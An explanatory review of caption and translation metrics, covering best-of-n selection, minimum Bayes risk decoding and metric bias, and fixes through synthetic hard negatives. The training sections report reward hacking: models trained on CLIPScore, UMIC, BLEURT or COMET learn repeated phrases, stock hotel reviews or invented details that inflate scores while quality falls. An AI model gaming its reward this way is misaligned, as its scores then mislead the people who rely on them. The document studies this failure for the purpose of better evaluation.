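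| Candidates | Score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Only about 1 in 26 random candidates is overrated by 1.77 or more, but the candidate the metric scores highest out of 100 is overrated by that much on average.

Assuming that quality and metric error have equal variance may overstate the metric's accuracy. A good captioning model can write 100 captions for a picture that hardly differ in quality. If the error then has four times the variance of the quality, 80% of the top-scoring caption's lead is error. CLIPScore probably has a similar ratio when the candidates are close, since it did little better than chance at choosing between two correct human captions.

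### When more candidates make the result worse

In the table, quality keeps rising with n. That can stop if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If a score is the sum of quality and heavy-tailed error, a very high score most likely comes from an output of ordinary quality with a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for independent quality and error, where quality has a much lighter tail. As the score threshold rises, the average quality of the outputs above it falls back toward the average for all outputs, so in the limit their higher scores are due entirely to error.

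Errors with light tails can also cause problems if they depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, outputs within one standard deviation of average quality have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation twice as large, and all other outputs have no error. Nearly all the highest scores then go to outputs of near-average quality.

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of selection with reward models, which are trained to produce the score being optimized. They used a large "gold" model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then used the smaller models to select the highest-scoring answer from as many as 60,000. As the number of answers grew, the gold score of the selected answer first rose and then fell, which cannot happen if errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores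 of two open reward models mostly looked normally distributed, so they suspect the cause is dependence between error and quality rather than heavy tails.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring correct output and the best-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct outputs score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect outputs are more spread out. If the scores are normal, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the best incorrect output catches up at roughly

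n* = exp[ (μ_correct − μ_incorrect)² / (2(σ_incorrect − σ_correct)²) ].

For example, suppose the scores of correct captions have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of false captions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. Then n* is about 23. If the means are 1.5 apart instead, n* is about 1,100.

A metric can do well in pair tests and still select false captions. Using it to choose between two candidates helps if it scores correct outputs above incorrect ones more than half the time, which is close to what a pair test measures. With hundreds of candidates, the result depends on the few highest scores, which have little effect on an average over pairs.

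The number of human judgements used to train a metric also limits how many candidates it can usefully select from. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and found that the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far selection moves the outputs from what the generating model would normally write. For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the gain levels off at a smaller n when the metric is trained on fewer comparisons.

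### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Most of the evidence on what the winners look like comes from machine translation. Many translation metrics need a reference translation, which does not exist when a system is translating something new. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* gets around this by using the candidates as references for one another. Each candidate h receives the average score

A(h) = (1/|S|) Σ u(x, h, h′),

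where x is the source sentence, u is the metric and the sum runs over all the candidates h′ in the set S. The candidate with the highest average wins. Say there are three candidates, and the metric gives 0.8 for A with B, 0.5 for A with C and 0.7 for B with C. Leaving out each candidate's comparison with itself, the averages are 0.65 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.60 for C, so B wins.

A reference-free metric can score each candidate directly. Translation researchers call such metrics quality estimation, and selecting with them is plain best-of-n.

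### Wrong numbers and names under COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used this kind of selection to look for gaps in COMET, a neural metric that compares a translation with both the source and a reference. They trained a German-to-English model and an English-to-German model, and drew 100 translations of each of about 2,000 news sentences. They then selected the highest-scoring translation of each sentence under two versions of COMET and, for comparison, under BLEU and chrF++, which matches short runs of characters as well as words.

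The researchers first read the top-scoring outputs. One German sentence said that a musician called Green left a band in 1970, but the translation with the highest COMET score gave the year as 1980. They found several cases like this, where the top-scoring translation got a number or name wrong even though most of the other candidates got it right.

To find out how common the problem was, they extracted the numbers with a program and checked the mismatches by hand, since some were correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". Genuine errors affected 4.4% of numbers under BLEU, 4.6% under chrF++, 7.2% under the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% under the 2021 version. The BLEU and chrF++ figures are needed for comparison because the translation models made some of these mistakes whatever the metric.

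The table gives F1 scores. A score of 100 means that all the numbers match the source or all the personal names match the reference. Beam search, the standard way to find a probable translation, does not use a metric.

| Selection by | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
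| BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| COMET (2020) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| COMET (2021) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
| COMET (2020), retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The evidence on names is weaker than on numbers, since the 2020 COMET did about as well as BLEU from German to English.

A metric might perform badly here only because the other candidates are poor references. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore changed one detail at a time in correct translations and measured how far the 2020 COMET score fell. From German to English, replacing one letter of a noun lowered the score by 0.270, about eleven times as much as replacing one digit of a number (0.024). When they repeated the test with human references, changes to nouns still lowered the score several times as much as changes to numbers.

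They then tried to fix this by retraining COMET with synthetic errors. They took translations from its training data, corrupted a number or name in each, and subtracted a fixed penalty from the human rating. They added about 61,000 of these examples to the original 640,000. With the largest of the three penalties they tried, COMET became more sensitive to several kinds of error and its scores agreed with human ratings almost as well as before, but it was still not very sensitive to a replaced digit. The last row of the table shows that the translations it selected had fewer errors than before retraining, but still more than those selected by the better of BLEU and chrF++ in every column. Adding more synthetic examples did not help.

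Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the language model inside COMET represents different numbers almost identically, which fine-tuning may not easily undo. They tested only one way of building and penalising the examples, so another method might work better. They also report results only for numbers and names, so it is unclear whether the retraining helped with other errors.

### Bias towards the metric used for selection

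Selecting outputs with a metric inflates their scores under that metric, and evaluating them with a different metric often fails to solve the problem. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected among them with many different metrics. Selecting with MetricX, a neural metric where lower is better, improved the MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.66. The score under XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, while BLEU fell from 26.4 to 18.1.

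Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Selecting translations with a single neural metric was generally no better than greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word each time. In four cases the raters found it significantly worse, although other neural metrics had scored the same output as significantly better. In earlier studies, people had preferred the selected translations. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came from fluency and style, where newer translation models have little left to improve.

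Combining metrics helped. The researchers ranked the candidates under several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination beat greedy decoding significantly overall and came first in five of the six language pairs. This is consistent with different metrics overrating different outputs.

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines individual sentences. When COMET was used to select from 20 candidates, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for about 63% of English-to-Chinese sentences, but for roughly a third they disagreed in COMET's favour. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Without selection, when two systems differ by that much, people prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. Comparing COMET with human scores showed the same distortion. Selecting with a language model as judge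 raised that judge's scores, while scores on the translation metrics worsened.

They also tried to correct the inflated scores by predicting COMET from several other metrics, using translations that no metric had selected. On systems from the 2024 WMT machine translation competition, the correction raised agreement with human rankings from 0.678 to 0.685 among strong systems and made practically no difference overall.

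Translation researchers now take this problem into account. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selected translations with one metric, evaluated them with five others and added human ratings for one language pair. In the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that select by metric, and that human evaluation would replace the ranking. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a different way to select, comparing candidates with each other in a round-robin vote, which agreed with human judgement much better than standard selection by metric.

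Captioning has much less evidence of this kind. *Hyperparameter-Free Approach for Faster Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2024) selected from 64 captions per COCO image by the similarity of their CLIP text embeddings. It evaluated the selected captions with BLEU and RefCLIPScore, a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions. RefCLIPScore also relies on CLIP, so a higher score would be weak evidence of better captions.

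In a closer parallel from image generation, a metric selects among images for a fixed text. *Flash-BoN* (2026) reports using ImageReward, which scores how well an image fits its prompt, to search for an image of "a plate without a banana but with two apples". The selected image contained a banana, and its ImageReward score was by far the highest among the images that the different metrics had selected. Ahmadi and Agrawal found similar trouble with negated sentences in caption metrics.

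### Why the winners tend to be fluent but false

A captioning or translation model learns to predict the next word, so most of its outputs are grammatical. Its candidates for one input therefore differ mainly in content, and if a metric overrates the candidate it scores highest, the flaw is likely to be in the content rather than the grammar.

The ratings of Kovacs and colleagues partly fit this account. For Chinese user reviews, selection with the reference-free version of MetricX lowered the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.18 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.20. The total penalty rose, though not significantly. Accuracy worsened for most language pairs, but not all. For English speech transcripts translated into German, for example, the same selection lowered both penalties.

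In one Chinese sentence, a seller says that an order has not shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. The translation that both MetricX and XCOMET-XXL scored highest said that the item was not in stock yet. It reads well, but a human rater marked it as a severe accuracy error. Two other metrics scored it below the greedy translation, which suggests that reviewers can save time by first reading the top-scoring translations on which unrelated metrics disagree.

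Minimum Bayes risk decoding may add to the problem. If many candidates contain the same invented detail, they raise one another's scores, and a metric that ignores the source cannot detect the invention. This particular risk does not apply to a reference-free caption metric, because it uses the picture.

### What selection cannot find

Selection can only return captions that the model generated. If a captioning model produces a certain kind of caption once in 10,000 attempts, a set of 100 candidates has a 1% chance of containing one. A padded caption such as "a horse in the horse area" may therefore never appear among the candidates, even if the metric would score it highly. Reinforcement learning can lead to such captions because it changes the model to make them more probable.

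Drawing more candidates is an inefficient remedy, since going from 100 to 60,000 raises K only from 3.6 to 10. Kwa and colleagues instead searched directly for token sequences that a reward model would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model, so no feasible amount of sampling would have produced it.

Selecting only the highest-scoring captions also hides those that the metric scores too low. To find them, a researcher has to read some of the low-scoring candidates as well.

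## Training a captioning model on a metric's score

In reinforcement learning, the captioning model writes a caption, the metric scores it, and training makes high-scoring captions more probable. The score is the *reward*, the quantity that training increases. Sometimes training raises the reward by exploiting errors in the metric, while the captions get no better or get worse, which is called *reward hacking*.

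### Self-critical training

Captioning researchers mostly use *self-critical training*, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues introduced in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016). It starts from a model that has already learned to imitate human captions. In that first stage, the model receives a picture I and the first words of a human caption, and has to predict the next word. For a caption with words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

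L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I).

Rennie and colleagues saw two problems with stopping there. A finished model continues from its own words, including its mistakes, whereas in training it always continued from correct ones. The training loss also differs from the metrics researchers use to judge the captions. A metric such as CIDEr can't simply replace the loss, because a tiny change to the model's weights usually changes no word of the caption, so the score usually stays the same and doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

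Reinforcement learning gets around this by working with probabilities. If the model samples a caption c at random and the metric gives it the score r(c), then

gradient of the average score = average of r(c) × ∇ log p(c).

It is therefore enough to score some sampled captions and adjust the probability of each. With one sample per picture, the gradient estimate is very noisy. If every caption scores between 0.6 and 0.9, for example, training raises the probability of every caption it samples, and only the differences between the increases show which captions are better. Subtracting a baseline b from the scores removes much of the noise. The average gradient stays the same as long as b does not depend on the sampled caption, because the probabilities of all captions always sum to 1, which makes the baseline's contribution average to zero.

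Rennie and colleagues used the score of the model's greedily decoded caption as the baseline. Training makes a sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the baseline and less probable if it scores lower. They used CIDEr as the reward, and training on it raised the best CIDEr score on COCO's official test from 104.9 to 114.7.

### Five metrics as rewards

Ma, Wang and colleagues used this method to test metrics in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics* (2024). If a metric overrates some kind of caption, a model trained on its score should produce captions of that kind. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

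The researchers took a standard Transformer with a vocabulary of 9,487 words and trained it on the human captions of 113,287 COCO images, going through the data 15 times. They then gave it 20 rounds of self-critical training, separately for each of five metrics. Their reward is the difference between the two scores, divided by the size of the default caption's score:

reward = (metric(sampled) − metric(greedy)) / |metric(greedy)|.

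If the sampled caption scores 0.770 and the greedy one 0.735, the reward is 0.035 / 0.735 = 0.048. Dividing in this way gives more weight to pictures whose default caption scores low. The paper prints the loss with a gradient sign in it, but the usual form is

L = −reward × log p(sampled caption),

where training treats the reward as a fixed number. The probability of a caption is the product of the probabilities of its words. A reward of 0.048 therefore pushes up every word in the caption, including any that did nothing for the score.

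Three of the five metrics were UMIC, CLIPScore and *BLIPScore*, which applies CLIPScore's calculation to embeddings from BLIP, another image-text model. The other two were versions of a metric that Hu, Chen and colleagues presented in *InfoMetIC* (2023). That metric aims to show what is wrong with a caption as well as to score it.

InfoMetIC divides the picture into regions and computes a CLIP embedding for each region and each word. Several layers combine these embeddings, and the metric then estimates which regions the caption mentions and which words the picture supports. Its score is the sum of two parts. "Vision recall" compares the embedding of the whole picture with a weighted average of the region embeddings, in which the mentioned regions count most. "Text precision" does the same for the whole caption and its words. A "plus" version adds CLIP's ordinary image-text similarity. For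 a picture of a dog carrying a bag through snow, "A dog on the snow" scores 6.33. Adding a bag to the caption raises the score to 8.14, and adding a hat instead lowers it to 6.05.

Some details of InfoMetIC's training look risky for a metric that will serve as a reward. To train it to detect wrong words, Hu and colleagues replaced one content word in a caption with a common word of the same type, excluding prepositions and conjunctions. They also trained it to give the highest vision recall to the human caption with the most content words for each picture. Both choices are reasonable for human-written captions, but neither trains the metric to penalize a caption that mentions the same ball three times.

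### Higher scores and repeated phrases

Before the self-critical stage, the captioning model scored 110.5 on CIDEr and 27.4 on METEOR. The table lists the results Ma and colleagues report for each reward.

| Metric used as reward | Its score before | Its score after | CIDEr after | METEOR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 66.5 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 | 77.2 | 52.6 | 27.3 |
| BLIPScore | 45.1 | 47.0 | 68.4 | 26.9 |
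| InfoMetIC | 40.3 | 46.3 | 47.5 | 26.9 |
| InfoMetIC plus | 10.9 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 |

All five scores rose, and CIDEr fell sharply every time. METEOR hardly changed except under UMIC. METEOR depends mainly on how many of the reference's words appear in the caption, so the captions probably still named the right things.

After training, the models repeated words and phrases in their captions. For one photograph, the model had originally written "a dog laying on a rug with a tennis ball". After training on CLIPScore, its caption contained "on a rug with a white ball" twice, followed by "and white ball". For a photograph of a green bus, the UMIC-trained model's caption included "some trees and some trees and some green trees and some", and the BLIPScore-trained model's caption ended with "a tree and a tree tree next the street next". Several captions in the paper are exactly 20 words long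 and stop mid-phrase, which suggests that the program cut them off at 20 words and that they would otherwise have continued.

A metric that does well on pair tests may not work well as a reward. Of the three metrics that Ahmadi and Agrawal tested, UMIC was by far the best at detecting shuffled words, but the captioning model's CIDEr score fell furthest when UMIC was the reward. A metric can be good at detecting shuffled words and still miss a repeated phrase, because the words in the phrase stay in their normal order.

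### Whether the captions really got worse

A low CIDEr score does not prove that a caption is bad, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. A caption with more true details shares less of its wording with the references. The usual version of CIDEr also penalises captions that differ in length from the references.

*Revisiting Image Captioning Training Paradigm via Direct CLIP-based Optimization* (Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of better captions getting a lower CIDEr. Its captioning model, trained on PAC-S with a method that keeps the model close to its starting point, reached a CIDEr of about 89, compared with 119.7 for SmallCap, another captioning model. People who compared captions from the two found those of the PAC-S-trained model more helpful about 72% of the time.

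The text of the captions in the Ma study is therefore the better evidence against them. Ma and colleagues report that nearly all the test-set captions had such problems, but they give no count and show captions for only three images. They did ask GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that reads images, to rate captions of 5,000 test images for accuracy, coherence and repetition. Their figures imply that the original model's captions scored about 14 to 23 points out of 100 higher than those of the models trained on the five metrics.

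Moratelli and colleagues measured how often self-critical training on CLIPScore produces ungrammatical captions. In their version of the experiment, the training raised CLIPScore from 0.758 to 0.865 and lowered CIDEr from 126.6 to 1.1. A grammar-checking program accepted only 2.6% of the resulting captions, and 3.9% and 24.7% when the model used two other sets of image features as input. It accepted about 95% of the captions from the researchers' own method, so it was not too strict. The broken captions contained about 9 to 12 repeated words each.

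PAC-S did less damage as a reward, with about 72% of captions passing the grammar check. One that failed described "rusted rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty rusty scissors". The 72% may overstate how well PAC-S works as a reward, because the researchers stopped each run when the score from a version of the metric that also uses references was highest. For PAC-S, that was after the first pass through the data, and further training made the captions worse.

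The broken captions did contain information about the images. Given a caption from the CLIPScore-trained model, CLIP picked out the right image among the test images 43.3% of the time, compared with 27.7% before that training. This comparison is biased because the model was trained on CLIP's own scores. The result still suggests that the model had learned to include more of each image's distinctive details, along with a lot of padding.

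Training can also ruin the captions without raising the metric's score. When Moratelli and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, CIDEr fell to 2.3, but CLIPScore also fell, from 0.758 to 0.732. This was a failed training run rather than reward hacking, and it provides little evidence about the metric.

In a third experiment, *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used the score from a compressed version of CLIP as the reward. This version had done slightly better than the original on the standard tests, with a tau of 51.6 on Flickr8k-Expert and 90.1% accuracy on pairs of captions that differ by one noun. But the captioning model trained on it reached a CIDEr of only 47.2, compared with 114.5 for the same model trained on CIDEr. Adding reference captions to the metric raised CIDEr only to 79.1. *L-CLIPScore* attributes the repetition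 to the fact that CLIP's score doesn't check grammar, as *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* did in 2022.

Three separate experiments found this result, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one program. However, all three used fairly small captioning models trained on COCO. Ma and colleagues note that they tested only one kind of model and that reinforcement learning becomes harder with a larger vocabulary. A stronger captioning model might exploit the same metrics differently or more slowly.

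### Why training produces broken text

Selection tends to find fluent errors, but training can produce text much further from normal, because each step starts from the previous step's model.

Suppose the original model adds a redundant phrase such as "with a white ball" to 1 caption in 50, and each such phrase raises the metric's score a little. If the additions are independent, about 1 caption in 125,000 will have three of them, so picking the best of 100 candidates will almost never select one. Training on the score first makes captions with one redundant phrase common. The model then has a 1-in-50 chance of adding a second phrase, and once training has made two common, it has the same chance of adding a third.

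The baseline in self-critical training makes this worse. Once the default caption contains a redundant phrase, a clean caption scores below it, so training makes the clean caption less probable.

The captioning model eventually writes text unlike anything the metric learned from. Few of CLIP's training texts probably looked like "tree tree next the street next", so its training did little to determine whether such a caption should score high or low. Some of these captions will score too high, largely by chance, and the captioning model will be trained to produce more like them.

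Many reinforcement learning methods limit this drift by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a penalty of strength β, Moratelli and colleagues give the standard result for the best possible model:

new probability of c ∝ old probability of c × exp(r(c) / β).

Suppose a broken caption starts out a million times less probable than a good one and scores 0.05 higher. With β = 0.01, the exponential multiplies its relative probability by 148, which leaves it about 6,700 times less probable than the good one. With β = 0.002, the factor is about 72 billion, and the broken caption becomes about 72,000 times more probable. Ordinary self-critical training has no penalty, so the best solution is the highest-scoring caption, however improbable it was at the start, and only the limited amount of training prevents the model from reaching it.

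*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that such errors built up when a translation model was repeatedly trained on its own highest-scoring outputs. In each round, the model writes eight translations of each sentence, a reference-free version of COMET scores them, and the model trains on the highest-scoring one. Translations that were far too long or in the wrong language stayed rare for much of the training and then surged.

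The metric had given higher scores to these errors from the beginning. For a Chinese heading about how to drink Red Label whisky, a correct English translation scored 2.84, the same translation followed by five invented drinking rules scored 5.60, and a German translation scored 4.58. After training with this reward, one model's average score on a different metric, BLEURT, dropped from 59.4 to 41.4 across four language directions with little training data. Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained with the same reward on the same languages, improved from 58.6 to 69.6, so the outcome also depends on the model.

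### Translation models trained on BLEURT

BLEURT scores a translation against a human reference, using a language model fine-tuned on human ratings. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used BLEURT and several other metrics as training targets for translation. The translation model produced 12 candidates for each sentence, and training shifted probability from low-scoring candidates to high-scoring ones.

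In English-to-German translation, BLEURT rose by 15% and BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to translate many different sentences as the same hotel review, which praises the hotel's location and helpful staff and contains a nonexistent German word. Two versions of this review, differing only in one capital letter, made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test translations. The review's BLEURT score was 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing the reader sunshine. During training, BLEURT scored every translation against a correct reference, so using references does not by itself prevent this kind of failure.

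Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which probably made such sentences easy for the model to produce. They suspect that BLEURT overrates these sentences because some of its own training data came from the same source. That seems plausible, but they did not test it by retraining without the reviews.

Another metric in the study, BARTScore, rates a translation by the probability a language model assigns to it. Training a German-to-English translation model on BARTScore led to outputs that repeated "Mallorca!". A language model can assign a very high probability to a repeated word, so adding such a score to a caption metric might not stop repetition.

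Not every metric or language pair led to a collapse. Training on BLEURT for translation into English also raised scores on other neural metrics. Training on COMET lowered BLEU but left most other scores stable. Yan and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove COMET is sound, because metrics that share a flaw could all rise together.

An earlier experiment with BLEURT went fairly well. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021) used an older version of the metric for training, and only for translation into English. For translation from Japanese, BLEU fell from 28.8 to 20.8, yet human raters found the translations about as good as before. Across three language pairs, raters judged that the new translations covered more of the meaning in 23% of cases and less in 17%, and they saw no difference in fluency. Readers can therefore find text acceptable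 despite a large drop in a word-matching metric, which is why the repetition in the captions matters more than their CIDEr.

Training can also produce errors that read well. *Translation with Thought* (2026) reports that a model trained only on COMET-type scores drifted towards vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, while BLEU fell quickly. *Mending the Holes* (2026) found various bad translations that MetricX overrates and that lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Repetition also remains a problem. The *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes repetitive outputs in the later stages of training a translation system, even though the reward combined a neural metric, ratings from a large language model and a check on terminology.

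## Writing hard negatives by rule or with a language model

One way to correct a metric that overrates captions such as "a girl feeds a white horse in the horse area" is to train it on similar captions labeled as bad. This requires no human raters, because a program can damage a correct caption and the damaged copy becomes a hard negative for the same picture. Researchers have built such negatives in several ways since 2018. The invented examples below apply each method to the same caption: "A girl in a yellow coat feeds a white horse."

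### Early negatives for a learned metric

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, trained a classifier to tell human captions from machine-written ones. Given an image, a candidate caption and, optionally, a reference caption, it outputs the probability that a person wrote the candidate. When trained only on human and machine captions, the classifier tended to label strings of random words as human. People used far more rare words than the captioning models of the time, so detecting rare words was enough to tell the two groups apart.

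The researchers fixed this with three kinds of negatives: captions of similar pictures, captions with shuffled words, and captions with two or more words replaced by random ones ("A girl umbrella a yellow coat seventeen a white horse"). They also added machine-generated captions with a more varied vocabulary.

Cui and colleagues considered this flexibility a main advantage of learned metrics. SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in a caption with those in the references, overrates long sentences with repeated clauses, and its fixed rules are hard to correct. Once someone notices a flaw in a learned metric, correcting it requires only new training examples.

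### Four rules and a margin: UMIC

Lee and colleagues made negatives for UMIC by damaging the human captions in COCO. They used four rules, based on the errors they had found in low-rated captions.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace 30% of the words, choosing only nouns, verbs and adjectives and keeping the part of speech | A girl in a red coat pulls a white cart |
| Take the caption of another picture, half the time a similar one | A boy strokes a brown horse by a fence |
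| Pick about 30% of the words and repeat or delete each | A girl girl in yellow coat feeds a white horse horse |
| Shuffle all the words | Horse a in yellow feeds girl white a coat a |

The figure of 30% comes from the length of machine captions, which average about ten words, around three of them keywords. Each training batch combines a correct caption with one negative of each kind, and the loss for a pair is

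loss = max(0, 0.2 − (S(correct) − S(negative))).

The loss requires the correct caption to score at least 0.2 higher than the negative. If the correct caption scores 0.70 and the negative scores 0.62, the gap is 0.08 and the loss is 0.12, so training pushes the two scores apart. If the negative scores 0.45, the gap is 0.25, the loss is 0 and the pair has no further effect. The required gap is the same for every kind of negative, so the loss does not require an unrelated caption to score lower than one with a few wrong words. The loss also compares only captions of the same picture, so it does little to make scores comparable across pictures.

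Training on these negatives raised Kendall's tau on Flickr8k from 43.1 to 46.8, a larger gain than on Composite or the researchers' own set of ratings. Accuracy on Pascal-50S rose from 84.7% to 85.1%. Most of UMIC's agreement with raters therefore comes from UNITER, its starting model. The negatives probably matter more for rejecting shuffled captions, which UMIC does much more reliably than CLIPScore.

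UMIC's training also included repeated words, but the captioning model that Ma and colleagues trained on its score still repeated itself. The rule repeats single words, as in Lee and colleagues' example, which ends in "suitcase suitcase". The captioning model repeated whole phrases joined by "and", which look quite different from the rule's output.

### A separate score for grammar

*Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* keeps CLIPScore as the reward for a captioning model and adds a second score for grammar. A small network called a grammar head takes CLIP's text embedding of a caption and outputs g, the estimated probability that the caption is grammatical. Human captions are its positives. For each negative, a program applies one of five operations at random:

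- copy a phrase of one to three words and insert it at up to three random places ("A girl in a yellow coat feeds a yellow coat a white horse")
- delete up to three consecutive words ("A girl in a yellow coat white horse")
- insert up to three random words ("A girl in a yellow spoon coat feeds a white horse")
- replace up to three words with random ones ("A girl in a yellow coat Tuesday a white horse")
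- shuffle all the words.

Unlike UMIC's rules, the first operation can repeat a whole phrase some distance from the original.

Training updates the grammar head and CLIP's text encoder together and leaves the image encoder fixed. CLIP's own contrastive loss stays in place, so that the text encoder continues to match captions with pictures. With y = 1 for a human caption and y = 0 for a damaged one, the usual loss for the grammar head is

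−y log g − (1 − y) log(1 − g).

The paper prints only the first term. That is presumably a shorthand, since without the second term the damaged captions would have no effect. The reward for the captioning model is then

reward = 2 × CLIPScore + g.

For example, a clean caption with a CLIPScore of 0.78 and a g of 0.95 gets 2.51. A padded caption with a higher CLIPScore of 0.86 but a g of 0.05 gets only 1.77. To make up for its poor grammar, the padded caption would need a CLIPScore 0.45 higher than the clean one. Training on CLIPScore alone raised the average CLIPScore by only about 0.10.

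The researchers trained a captioning model on COCO with several rewards. Recall at 1 is the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranks the correct image first.

| Reward | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIPScore | Recall at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of human captions) | 110.3 | 27.2 | 0.758 | 21.8 |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 28.7 | 0.759 | 20.9 |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 18.7 | 0.860 | 42.5 |
| CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 28.8 | 0.772 | 24.4 |
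| CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 24.9 | 0.793 | 35.8 |

Adding the grammar score raised CIDEr from 11.2 to 71.0 and removed the most obvious padding. For a picture of an airport, the model trained on CLIPScore alone wrote a caption ending "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The model trained with the grammar score as well wrote "a lot of airplanes parked on a wet airport terminal".

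Recall fell from 42.5% to 35.8%. Some of the lost recall probably came from padding that helped CLIP retrieval but not human readers. The 35.8% is still higher than the 29.5% for human captions, although recall measured with CLIP is biased toward captions from a model trained on CLIP's score.

The gap in CIDEr between 71.0 and 124.9 is partly due to the short COCO references. The researchers collected new references for 1,000 images, asking for the background, the objects and the relations between them. The model with the grammar score reached a CIDEr of 19.3 against these references, compared with 12.8 for the model trained on CIDEr and 13.9 for the one trained on CLIPScore alone.

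They also ran a small preference study, in which ten people per question compared captions for 50 images. The model with the grammar score got 51.0% of the votes and the model trained on CIDEr got 30.8%, and the rest were ties. Against the model that had only imitated human captions, the split was 49.0% to 41.8%, which could be chance with 500 votes. The study did not include the model trained on CLIPScore alone, and none of its questions was about grammar specifically. It is therefore better evidence that people like detailed captions than that the grammar score works.

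The grammar head does not receive the picture, so it cannot penalize a fluent caption for being false. Some odd captions also remained. For a picture of a man riding a bicycle beside a train, the model with the grammar score described "a person walking on a bike".

### Changing the text encoder: PR-MCS

Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *PR-MCS*, built the penalty into the embeddings instead of adding a separate score. They repeated words in 3,000 COCO captions and found that CLIPScore did not fall. They then fine-tuned a multilingual version of CLIP's text encoder on triples of a picture, its caption and a damaged copy of the caption. Three extra losses pull the original caption's embedding towards the picture's and push the damaged caption's embedding away from both until the cosine similarity falls to 0.1.

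The damage includes shuffling, deleting, repeating and masking words, and swapping the main objects within the sentence, as in "A horse in a yellow girl feeds a white coat". In one example, repeating words and swapping objects raised the ordinary score from 0.948 to 0.959 but lowered the PR-MCS score from 1.045 to 0.603.

Most of these damaged captions can be recognised as broken without seeing the picture. The text encoder can therefore learn to give strange text a lower score without comparing it more carefully with the image. This helps against repetition, but may not help much with a fluent but incorrect caption such as "A girl in a white coat feeds a yellow horse".

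### Errors written by a language model: BEiTScore

Simple rules have trouble producing sentences that are both fluent and wrong in a chosen way. For BEiTScore, Gomes and colleagues had Qwen3, an open language model, rewrite correct captions with one type of error at a time:

- a wrong noun or adjective ("A girl in a green coat feeds a white horse")
- a wrong action ("A girl in a yellow coat brushes a white horse")
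- exchanged roles ("A white horse feeds a girl in a yellow coat")
- a wrong number ("Two girls in yellow coats feed a white horse")
- a wrong position or wrong text on a sign, where the caption mentions one.

Adding existing pairs from the FOIL-It dataset brought the total to about 1.06 million pairs of correct and wrong captions. Many came from datasets with long descriptions, because the researchers suspected that small metrics do poorly on long captions mainly because they are trained on too few of them.

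They added two kinds of negatives during training. One kind came from a program that repeated nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs and shuffled words and sentences, to counter the repetition that Ma and colleagues had found. The other consisted of captions of other pictures that a retrieval model scored as similar, sorted into easy, medium and hard.

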